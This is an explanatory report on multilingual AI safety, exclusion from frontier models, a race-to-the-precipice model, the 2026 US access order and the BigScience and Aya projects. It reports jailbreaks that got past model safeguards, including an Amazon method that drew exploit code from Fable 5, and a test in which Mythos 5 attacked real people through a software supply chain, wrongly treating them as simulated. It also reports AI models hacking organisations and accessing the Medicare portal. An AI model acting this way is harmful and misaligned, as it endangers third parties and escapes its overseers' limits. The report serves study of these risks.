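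They found the opposite. Across 14 models, asking in Korean lowered the harm score by about 10 points out of 100, and moving the scene to Korea lowered it by about 4. The wording of the prompts may explain some of this. When the researchers removed the elaborate disguises and asked plainly, the advantage of Korean shrank for closed models and reversed for open-weight ones. The Korean answers were also about half as long as the English ones, which leaves less room for harmful detail.

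In individual cases, models sometimes refused only the American version of a request and sometimes only the Korean one. Llama 4 Maverick refused to plan a smuggling route from Mexico to the United States, then planned one from China to Korea. Claude Opus 4.5 explained how to get an untraceable gun in Dallas but refused for Incheon, citing Korean law. Lee and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations, not as proof of a cause.

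Lee and colleagues also describe two other Korean tests, CAGE and KSAFE-MM, in which prompts adapted to Korean culture got past safeguards more often than direct translations or generic prompts did. The tests differ in how the prompts were written and the answers scored, so the results may not conflict. Together they suggest that a test adapted by native speakers gives a different result from a translated one, and that nobody can tell in advance which will make a model look less safe. Developers therefore can't account for culture by lowering a translated test's score by a fixed amount.

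### Better models may close the gap anyway

The gap might exist only because models are weak. If so, developers could close it by making models more capable, without involving more speakers.

Models are getting better at low-resource languages. *M-GATE* (2026) found that their average translation score in these languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 across successive releases, while the average for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models reach about 0.74 in low-resource languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found less encouraging results in low-resource African and South American languages, where only Gemini 3 Flash remained clearly usable, with a score of 75.4. The next-best model scored 43.7. Both studies measure ability, which makes safe behaviour possible but does not ensure it.

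Lee and colleagues provide the best direct evidence on safety. They repeated an older test, MultiJail, on 13 more recent models in ten languages. Overall, the models answered unsafely 24.5% of the time in low-resource languages and 22.2% of the time in high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Results for individual models vary far more.

| Model | Unsafe answers in low-resource languages, compared with high-resource ones (percentage points) |
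|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| EXAONE 3.5 (7.8 billion parameters) | +9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | +17.4 |

Lee and colleagues mark only the figures for Qwen and Mistral as statistically significant. They write that the gap is within one point of zero for every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but their figure for Gemini 3 Pro is outside that range. Even so, the gap had nearly disappeared for several of the strongest models.

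*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) also found a safety gap between languages in a small Llama 3.1 model. The model gave unsafe answers to none of 75 harmful prompts in English, but to 35 of 375 (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. One program translated the prompts and another graded the answers, so the exact rate is uncertain. People often choose small open-weight models because they run on cheap computers, which matters most where money and internet access are scarce. Users who have few alternatives to these models may therefore be the least protected from unsafe answers.

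*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models from 0 to 1 for safety, first in English and then in four languages together. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 both times. Most of the others scored slightly lower in the four languages, and Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped the most, from 0.65 to 0.53. This comparison understates the loss because the four-language score includes English. The sample sizes suggest that English made up a quarter of the total. If so, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages, which is a drop of 0.16 rather than 0.12. Scores varied even more between models, and Mistral Large scored 0.20 even in English. For many users, switching to a higher-scoring model would improve safety more than closing the language gap in their current one.

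Companies' own tests show a similar result, although they cover few languages. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview's responses to harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and found minimal differences. For the newer Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports overall results comparable to those of Opus 4.8. None of the seven languages in the Mythos test is low-resource by the Common Crawl measure. The MultiJail test includes languages with less text in Common Crawl, but the three it classes as low-resource, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, each have tens of millions of speakers, and Common Crawl contains enough Bengali to put it in the middle group. Good results in these languages are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in Luo or Maasai.

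Broken language also makes scores hard to interpret. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that safety tests in poorly covered languages often fail to distinguish unsafe behaviour from bad grammar. They also tend to count only refusals, so they miss cases where a model accepts a user's dangerous assumption, for example that a child should take an adult dose. A model can also appear safe because it writes the language badly. If it produces gibberish when asked in Telugu how to make a weapon, a grader may record the answer as safe. If the model's Telugu then improves faster than its safety training in Telugu, it will become more dangerous to the people who can now use it.

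Greater ability plausibly explains why the gap between languages in refusing plainly harmful requests has almost disappeared in the strongest closed models. But nobody outside the companies can tell whether it narrowed without participation from speakers of those languages. Developers may have hired hundreds of native speakers, or none, to write and grade prompts. Peppin and colleagues found that developers don't consistently disclose how much work went into each language.

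### The effect of participation itself

There is reasonable evidence that speakers' labour helps make AI safer. Human annotators caught 40 unacceptable Japanese answers that a grading model had passed, and training on local people's judgements made models less culturally harmful. There is also evidence that developers can make models much safer with little human labour. Peppin and colleagues report that Cohere taught its Aya 101 model to refuse by training it on a "teacher" model's safe answers, which cut harmful answers to hostile prompts by 78 to 89%.

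None of these studies tests whether people who share in decisions make a model safer than people who only supply labour. In the joint exercise, Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, and Kenya's team annotated the Swahili answers. Adan and colleagues distinguish contributing content to a test from setting its rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it. No one ran a version of the test in which the Kenyan team chose the harms. The team might have chosen different ones, and those might have revealed failures that the common list missed.

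A proper experiment would start with three copies of one open-weight model. Developers would give the first additional general training and train the second on safety examples that paid Swahili speakers wrote and graded following the developers' instructions. For the third, the same number of Swahili speakers would do this work on the same budget, but they would also decide which harms to work on and when the model was fit to release. New annotators, who didn't know which copy they were judging, would then test all three on problems collected from ordinary users.

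The human work need not be expensive. The speakers who adapted prompts for Lee and colleagues usually spent 30 to 60 minutes on each prompt with a local setting, so 670 of them would take roughly 335 to 670 hours. If the third copy were no safer than the second, the case for giving speakers a vote would have to rest on legitimacy rather than safety.

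## What happens when some groups build powerful systems in isolation

Exclusion might also make AI more dangerous by changing how its builders behave. A country that loses access to another's work may start its own programme, and countries that distrust one another may skip precautions to finish first. The theory of technology races supports part of this fear, but it also gives some reasons to prefer secrecy and few competitors.

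### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the fear into mathematics. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has four ingredients:

- Capability is how good a team is at building AI. Each team draws its capability at random between 0 and a maximum called μ.
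- The safety level runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). It is also the probability that the winner's system works as intended. If the system fails, it causes a disaster.
- Enmity is how much a team minds losing to a rival. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- Teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 point, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity. The teams play a Nash equilibrium, in which each picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick.

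Suppose that everyone's capability is public, enmity is 1, and the leader is ahead of the second team by 0.1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, the second team could win with any level below 0.2. It would accept a more than 80% chance of disaster to do so, because it gets nothing from losing. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.1. The second team could then overtake it only by abandoning all precautions, but certain disaster is no better for that team than losing, so it stops competing. The leader wins with a 90% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.5 would let it keep safety at 0.5, and halving the enmity would let a leader who is 0.1 ahead keep safety at 0.2.

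Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely because the runner-up tends to be closer to the leader. The average gap between the top two teams is a third of the range of capabilities when there are two teams and a sixth when there are five.

More information can also be harmful. A leader that sees a rival just behind knows that a small cut in safety would change the result, while a team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, can't tell whether it would. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

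| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams cut corners on safety then, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

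In the model, whether isolation is dangerous depends on its effects. Shutting a country out lowers the danger if it prevents another team from forming, but raises the danger if the country starts a team anyway or comes to resent the leader. Keeping progress secret would usually reduce the danger, though Armstrong and colleagues point out that it also makes trust and agreement harder. They suggest that teams share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge. A merger reduces the number of competitors without leaving anyone out, but the teams must trust each other first.

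### What the model leaves out

The percentages in the table aren't forecasts, since nobody can measure a real team's enmity. The model also assumes that there is one race with one winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, several companies release systems every few months, and a company in second place can do damage while it is still testing.

Above all, the model leaves out everyone who isn't racing. Most people belong to no team and have no say in the safety level, but a disaster would harm them too. An outsider who didn't care which team won would always want full safety, and one who expected no share of the benefits might prefer that nobody built the system. The teams consider neither preference. If outsiders suffered most of the damage, a team would also have less to lose from a disaster than the model assumes and would probably take more risks.

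### Britain and the American bomb

The history of nuclear weapons provides well-documented evidence on whether exclusion creates new competitors. In 1941 British scientists concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible, which helped persuade the United States to begin work in earnest. In 1943 the two governments agreed to pool their efforts, and British scientists joined the laboratory at Los Alamos. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note promising that full collaboration would continue after the war. Few American officials knew about the note, and the American copy was misfiled.

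Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. It forbade Americans to share secret nuclear information with any other country, including wartime partners. Spying was a real concern. While Congress was considering the bill, British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, had given the Soviets much more, although the Americans learned this only later.

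In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain exploded its first device off the coast of Western Australia on 3 October 1952. It successfully tested a powerful hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union alarmed Washington by launching the first satellite. The United States resumed cooperation only after Britain had shown that it could build these weapons without American help. Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in the summer of 1958, and the two countries signed an agreement to cooperate on nuclear weapons that July.

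The Act was probably not the only cause of the British programme. British ministers wanted a weapon that didn't depend on Washington's goodwill, and they might have built one even with American help. But the Act didn't stop Britain from becoming a nuclear power, and it made the British solve many problems that Americans had already solved.

This isolation made the work somewhat less safe. In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale, in the north-west of England, caught fire while its operators were heating the graphite core to release energy stored in it. Americans had more experience with graphite reactors, but the British had worked out much of the procedure for themselves. Isolation was only part of the cause. The government had also pushed the reactor hard to get material for a hydrogen bomb. For weeks after the fire, farmers across about 500 square kilometres had to pour away their milk.

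The British tests also harmed people who had no part in the competition. At Emu Field in South Australia in 1953, the testers exploded a bomb in winds that their own studies had shown would spread too much fallout. An Australian royal commission found in 1985 that the testers had failed to consider Aboriginal people living downwind.

The comparison with AI fails in several places. British scientists had helped design the American bomb, so the Act came too late to keep the knowledge from them. Few of the countries that lost access to an AI model in 2026 had a comparable team or the computers it would need. The Act withheld knowledge, whereas the American order of 2026 withheld the use of a finished product whose design foreigners had never seen. Unlike a bomb, an AI model that finds security holes can also help a hospital repair its network, so losing the model hurts defenders immediately.

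Finally, American AI models have free substitutes, which the American bomb did not. The AI Security Institute, Britain's government testing body, found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on tests of hacking ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A country that loses access to a closed model may therefore only need to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability.

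### The order of 12 June 2026

The American exclusion of 2026 was much shorter than the one after the war and came without warning. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was sold to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

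The order gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Anthropic is right, the order denied Britons and Kenyans an ability that anyone could already get from a Chinese company. However, Anthropic was reporting its own tests and wanted its product back on sale.

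The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations. Anthropic confirmed the approval, but the South China Morning Post attributed the figure of more than 100 organisations to a single unnamed source. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, which returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5.

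*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), in Fortune, called the result a fragile truce. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. It promised American agencies earlier access to its strongest models, staff to work alongside their testers, and computing power for their research. Foreign users had also lost service under the order, but Anthropic made these promises only to the US government.

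### Foreign testers in the autumn

The European Union had been seeking access since the spring. In late May, Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the two sides spent months negotiating the type and scope of that access while the American order complicated the talks. On 10 September, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), he added that the agency would not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

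Britain's AI Security Institute was among the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos, and Anthropic consulted it before releasing Fable 5, but the institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before it launched on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The Financial Times broke the news. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

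By late September, then, public statements and press reports gave this picture:

| | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Had tested it by July | No access | Tested it before release |
| ENISA | Began testing by 10 September | No access | Was testing it |

BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is the source for ENISA's work on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. The institute and the Commission confirmed most of the other entries themselves. Nobody has confirmed why Mythos 5.1 stayed in the United States. Unnamed British officials spoke of a protectionist shift among American companies, but the decision might equally have come from the White House or from security concerns about one unusually strong model.

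The evidence for a wider restriction is weaker. On 25 September Politico reported, citing anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had examined them. Neither company replied to ITPro for its article *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The White House reportedly wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). One senior official told Politico the reason was that "they're American companies".

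The request may not have existed in that form, and The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had already reversed it. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) noted that the companies and the president's representatives had not commented. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it was unclear whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

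Narayan said he was very confident of future access, but that a country reliant on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His confidence has been justified so far. OpenAI said in December that the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. But the access may have depended on political connections. Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) cites a Telegraph report that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, and Narayan credited King Charles's recent AI summit with bringing ministers and technology bosses together. A country with weaker ties to Washington would have found it harder to get the request reversed.

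### People who were not in the race

The disputes over testing mostly involved rich governments that had some access and wanted more. Other people had no part in the work but were exposed to its mistakes. In July Anthropic said that its models had hacked three organisations, and in August OpenAI described how a group of its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face. Both companies were still testing their systems at the time, and the race model doesn't account for harm during testing.

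Australia has no frontier AI developer, and the patients who use Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, had no say in how developers built or tested these systems. In June 2026 an AI system accessed the Medicare portal, but nobody told the Australian government until September. The access doesn't prove that any records were taken, but the delay still did harm because the government went about three months without the information it needed to investigate, secure the portal or warn patients.

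Australians were missing information, so letting them use the model would not have solved this problem. A rule requiring developers to tell an affected government at once would have helped far more. President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, but a report to the US government helps the Australian government only if someone passes it on.

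A British incident shows both the risks and the value of wider access. In July, during a test by the AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise through a software supply chain, by tampering with programs they rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

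The British testers needed access to make this discovery, and they published it for everyone. But the dangerous behaviour also occurred on their systems. Every new testing site is another place where a model can escape its limits, so each one needs strong containment before it receives a model.

People outside the groups that build frontier models can still be harmed by AI even when their government has access to test those models. In late November an AI-assisted attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and on the fifth day millions of benefit claimants still could not use many of its online services. The Canadian government and the European Commission suffered separate AI-assisted attacks, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). All three had received some form of vetted access to frontier models. The British government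 had not named the attacker, so the British case supports neither open release nor tighter restriction.

### What early access did for defenders

Anthropic meant Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. By early June its partners came from more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*, which made the programme less American than the June order suggests. In Britain, two government pilots used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots in official systems, many of which an attacker with the same model might have found first.

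Early testing can also help people who never use the model. In December the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network the institute had built to be hard to attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging all British organisations to reconsider their risk assessments.

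The test conditions favoured the models, so the result doesn't mean that they could break into any company for $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and some standard Windows protections were off. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than intended. Still, the organisations that received the warning had more time to prepare than if they had learned of these abilities from an attack.

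If the British institute lost access, Americans would lose information too, because its published test results give them a check on both the companies and their own government. The US government's testing centre has stopped publishing its research and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the US centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

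Early access helps defenders much less if they can't act on what they find. In an ENISA survey, 45% of companies that manage computer systems for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that AI is making flaws easier to find, and that deciding which ones matter and fixing them are now the slow steps. More models would speed up those steps only if the companies also had the staff to use them.

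Delayed access adds to the time it takes to fix flaws. ENISA received Mythos 5 about three months after its launch. If it found a serious flaw immediately and a slow company took three more months to install the fix, the fix would be in place about six months after launch. By then, on the British institute's estimate, an open-weight model might be able to find the same flaw, and attackers could use that model without permission. The estimate comes from earlier models, so Mythos 5 may keep its lead for longer. But attackers can wait for an open-weight model to catch up, so defenders need to finish their repairs before that happens.

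This weakens the American case for going first. A few weeks' early access to models could protect everyone by letting the firms that maintain widely used software repair it before many people can search it for holes. But not all of those firms are American, and many foreign hospitals and banks run American software. Even American companies found the rules hard to follow, judging by The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, which describes uncertainty over the "trusted partner" programme that decides who gets models early. Choosing organisations by the software they maintain would protect more people than choosing them by nationality.

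### Rival programmes or announcements

By December 2026 the June order had prompted many statements but no known new frontier programme. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call", though his company sells an alternative to American models. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) describes calls in Canada for middle powers to guarantee their access to foreign models, which is a different aim from building their own.

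European governments also mostly asked for rules. When the European Union's digital ministers met on 1 December, several wanted an international agreement on controlling advanced AI, and Hungary had proposed placing independent evaluators inside frontier laboratories. Others called for more investment, though the Union has very few frontier laboratories of its own, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. Britain set up a task force to protect government computers, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Public models such as Apertus existed before the order, so it can't have caused them.

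China is the most plausible example of exclusion encouraging a rival. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and China has invested heavily in making its own. But the Chinese government had already announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI. As with the British bomb, exclusion may have strengthened an existing ambition, and it may also have slowed the work by making computing power scarcer.

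In the race model's terms, the events of 2026 seem to have changed enmity more than the number of teams. British officials began to talk about American protectionism, and Canadians about the risk of relying on American technology. Neither country became a frontier competitor, probably in large part because of the cost of the computing power needed to build an alternative. Enmity matters less in the model when it comes from a country that isn't racing, but it could make that country less willing to share information about an attack or join an agreement to slow down.

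Six months is also too short to judge. British ministers took five months from the signing of the Atomic Energy Act to decide to build an atomic bomb, and nearly six more years to test one. They also kept the decision secret from the public for over a year, so a government that made a similar decision about AI after the June order might not have announced it yet.

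## What people decided in multilingual research projects

Researchers had been building and studying AI together across borders for several years before the disputes of 2026. Several organisers published frank accounts of these projects, which show what participants get to decide when nobody shuts them out. The number of people or countries that took part matters, but so do the language a group worked in, who chose its goals, who held the computing power and what the work produced.

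### How BigScience began

BigScience ran from 2021 to 2022 and trained BLOOM, one of the largest multilingual language models of its day. The idea came from talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the two French public bodies that build and run the Jean Zay supercomputer. According to the organisers' own account, *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), those involved soon settled on training a model with about 100 billion parameters on the machine's nearly 2,700 graphics processors. The founders objected that companies trained such models in private, without oversight from other researchers or from the people most likely to be hurt. Their application for a public grant of computing time emphasised openness, inclusion and responsibility.

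The main goal and the computer had already been chosen when later participants joined. They could decide which languages the model would learn, where its text came from and what its licence allowed. But the grant was for a large language model, so a group that wanted to build a hundred small speech recognisers would have needed support from elsewhere.

More than 1,200 people registered, and Akiki and colleagues could trace contributions to the released products for 365 of them, about 30%. Some of the others may have shaped decisions in discussions without leaving a trace. The traced contributors lived in 38 countries, most commonly the United States. The only African countries the organisers name are Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana. They counted people by residence, so a Nigerian student in Boston would be counted under the United States.

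The organisers tried to avoid "helicopter research", in which outsiders collect a community's data and leave. While still working out the project's approach, they contacted grassroots groups, national libraries and universities outside their own networks. They also looked for diversity among group leaders as well as members. Participants could do research that didn't feed into BLOOM, and some working groups on medical and historical texts became separate projects.

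The project started with 10 working groups and ended with 30, because anyone could propose a new one. The groups covered subjects including engineering, data, evaluation, law and ethics, and people could join several. Before acting on a decision, a group was supposed to address the concerns of everyone who was directly affected by it or had relevant expertise. Most discussion took place in writing so that people in different time zones could follow, but the organisers found that subtle points still needed live meetings, which were hard to schedule across continents.

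The participants also wrote an ethical charter. Its method came partly from the Confucian principle of harmony, under which people need not rank values in the same order. Few people engaged with the charter until there was a first draft. The organisers then put the final version to participants in a questionnaire. This reached those who had no time for a long ethical debate, but gave them less room to argue over individual points.

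### Choosing BLOOM's languages and data

The choice of languages is the clearest case of shared decision-making in BigScience. According to *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), the project began with eight of the world's largest languages and invited fluent speakers to help. On the advice of language communities, it expanded Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, which includes most languages of sub-Saharan Africa, and Hindi and Urdu to other Indic languages. Any three participants fluent in another language could then add it if they agreed to select the sources and guide the processing.

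The rule gave small groups power, but only over languages whose speakers had already found the project. The final list of 46 includes Chitumbuka, spoken mainly in Malawi and Zambia, but not German, Russian or Japanese.

Including a language in BLOOM didn't mean that the training data contained much text in it. The shares below are calculated from the sizes that Le Scao and colleagues give for ROOTS, BLOOM's 1.61-terabyte training collection.

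| Language | Text in ROOTS | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| English | 485 gigabytes | 30% |
| Simplified Chinese | 261 gigabytes | 16% |
| French | 208 gigabytes | 13% |
| 21 Niger-Congo languages together | 0.4 gigabytes | 0.03% |
| Chitumbuka alone | 170 kilobytes | 0.00001% |

Nearly half of BLOOM's languages together made up a few hundredths of one per cent of its training text, and the Chitumbuka portion was about the length of a short book.

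At events run with Masakhane, Machine Learning Tokyo and LatinX in AI, participants helped to identify 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language category. Fluent speakers set the limits that a filter used to remove spam and broken text, so Yoruba text wasn't judged by rules designed for English. But the sources participants chose didn't provide enough text for the computing grant, so the project took 38% of ROOTS from OSCAR, a ready-made collection of web pages. This gave participants less control over the model's training data.

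BigScience's data governance group designed an international network in which the people and institutions with rights over text would sign agreements with those who stored it, setting out how others could use it. BigScience could not set up the full network before training began. It asked some owners for permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, and kept the sources separate for as long as possible so that it could handle each one properly. It could publish only 223 of the 498 parts of ROOTS because of licences, privacy risks or agreements with owners.

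Participants had more success with the licence. Anyone may download BLOOM for free, but the licence forbids 13 kinds of use, based on the model's known limits and the ethical charter. The computer code has an ordinary open-source licence without those restrictions.

### How well BLOOM worked

BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. Le Scao and colleagues report that its accuracy on one set of English tests was roughly level with the original GPT-3's and below that of Meta's OPT, a model of almost the same size. On a different set, BLOOM equalled or beat OPT when both models were given one worked example first. Training on 46 languages had therefore done little harm to its performance in English, although OpenAI's newer models were already ahead.

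BLOOM's results in other languages depended on the direction of translation. The table compares BLOOM, which was given one example, with a version of M2M-100, a specialised translation system about 290 times smaller. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with a human translation.

| Translation | BLOOM | M2M-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili to English | 37.4 | 30.4 |
| English to Swahili | 20.5 | 26.9 |
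| Hindi to English | 35.1 | 27.9 |
| English to Hindi | 27.2 | 28.1 |
| English to Yoruba | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Swahili to Yoruba | 1.3 | 1.3 |

BLOOM was better at translating Swahili and Hindi into English than at writing either language. An English-speaking researcher could use it to read a Swahili newspaper, but a Swahili speaker who wanted to read an English one would have got a better translation from a smaller system. Although Yoruba speakers had got their language included in BLOOM, the model could not write it, and they got almost nothing usable from either system.

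### What BigScience's organisers would change

Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that many of the project's tasks should have been done in sequence. A group needs rules for handling data before it collects any, and it needs the data before it can analyse what is wrong with it. But the grant fixed when the supercomputer would be available, so the groups did much of this work at the same time. One result was that the data network was left unfinished.

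Consensus worked badly in BigScience when a deadline was near. Hugging Face often got the project through by assigning its own staff, and Akiki and colleagues doubt that BigScience would have achieved as much without them. Two Hugging Face employees managed the programme, one of them full-time, and the main discussions took place on the company's chat system, which participants entered as guests. People with salaries and time have an advantage when a group has to decide something quickly, though none of this means that Hugging Face overruled anyone.

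BigScience never became a legal entity. That made it easier for employees of technology companies to join without their managers' formal approval, but companies with strict legal departments found it harder to take part. It also meant that the project couldn't pay contributors or buy a licence for a useful data set. Some people hoped for jobs, training or their names on papers, and others believed in the project. A student in Accra with a paid evening job would have less time to volunteer than an engineer in Paris.

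At the end of the project, the organisers surveyed the participants. Respondents praised the project's openness and the work within their groups, but complained that the groups communicated poorly with one another, that latecomers got lost among the channels, and that English dominated. Most wanted more direction. Only 24 people replied, about 2% of registered participants, and people who had drifted away were probably the least likely to answer. The criticism of English deserves more weight than such a small sample would normally justify, because anyone who couldn't follow the discussions in English would have had trouble joining in at all.

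The organisers acknowledge that a few engineers could have trained a multilingual model from existing web text without most of the volunteers. Wide participation was still worthwhile because it produced the language list, the records of where data came from, the licence and at least 16 research papers. The volunteers' effect on BLOOM's performance is unknown because nobody trained a comparison model without them.

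### Aya: three thousand volunteers

Cohere's research lab, then called Cohere For AI, needed prompts paired with good answers, which developers use to teach a raw model to follow instructions. Volunteers in its Aya project wrote them. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,997 registered users in 119 countries. Over about eight months, they produced 204,114 examples in 65 languages, with only 2% in English. Anyone fluent in a language could join, and nearly half worked on a phone.

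The lab recruited through six Regional Leads, volunteers who came from the regions they led and were already active in the lab's projects or in other open research. The Regional Leads chose 84 Language Ambassadors, who found speakers, ran meetings in their languages and picked suitable sources. At first, people could register only with an account on the chat service Discord, which few people use in some countries. When the lab let them use Google accounts instead, registrations jumped in several new countries. About 68% of the users were men, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35.

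Volunteers contributed very unevenly across languages, with 14,597 examples in Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, and 79 in Kurdish. Half the languages had 15 annotators or fewer. In 12 languages, five people or fewer wrote everything, and one person supplied all the Zulu examples and another all the Sindhi. A model trained on the Zulu examples learns how one volunteer answers questions, including any odd habits.

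War and poor infrastructure also affected who could contribute. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers started strongly and then withdrew because of the civil war in Myanmar. Power cuts ended some people's meetings early. The organisers sent clothing to the most active volunteers as thanks, but no carrier they tried would deliver to Somalia or Yemen, and sending one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost 294 US dollars.

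Halfway through, the organisers changed how they ranked volunteers on a public leaderboard. Before that, people had earned points mainly for quantity. The new "Aya Score" was:

Score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + (T₊ / T) × C

E is the number of existing examples a volunteer edited, and Q is the average rating other volunteers gave the edits, from 1 to 5, where 3 means no noticeable improvement. C is the number of original examples the volunteer wrote, T is how many of them others had judged, and T₊ is how many of those they liked. A volunteer with 100 edits averaging 4 and 50 original examples, 80% of them liked, would score 1 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 140. If the edits averaged 3 instead, they would add nothing to the score.

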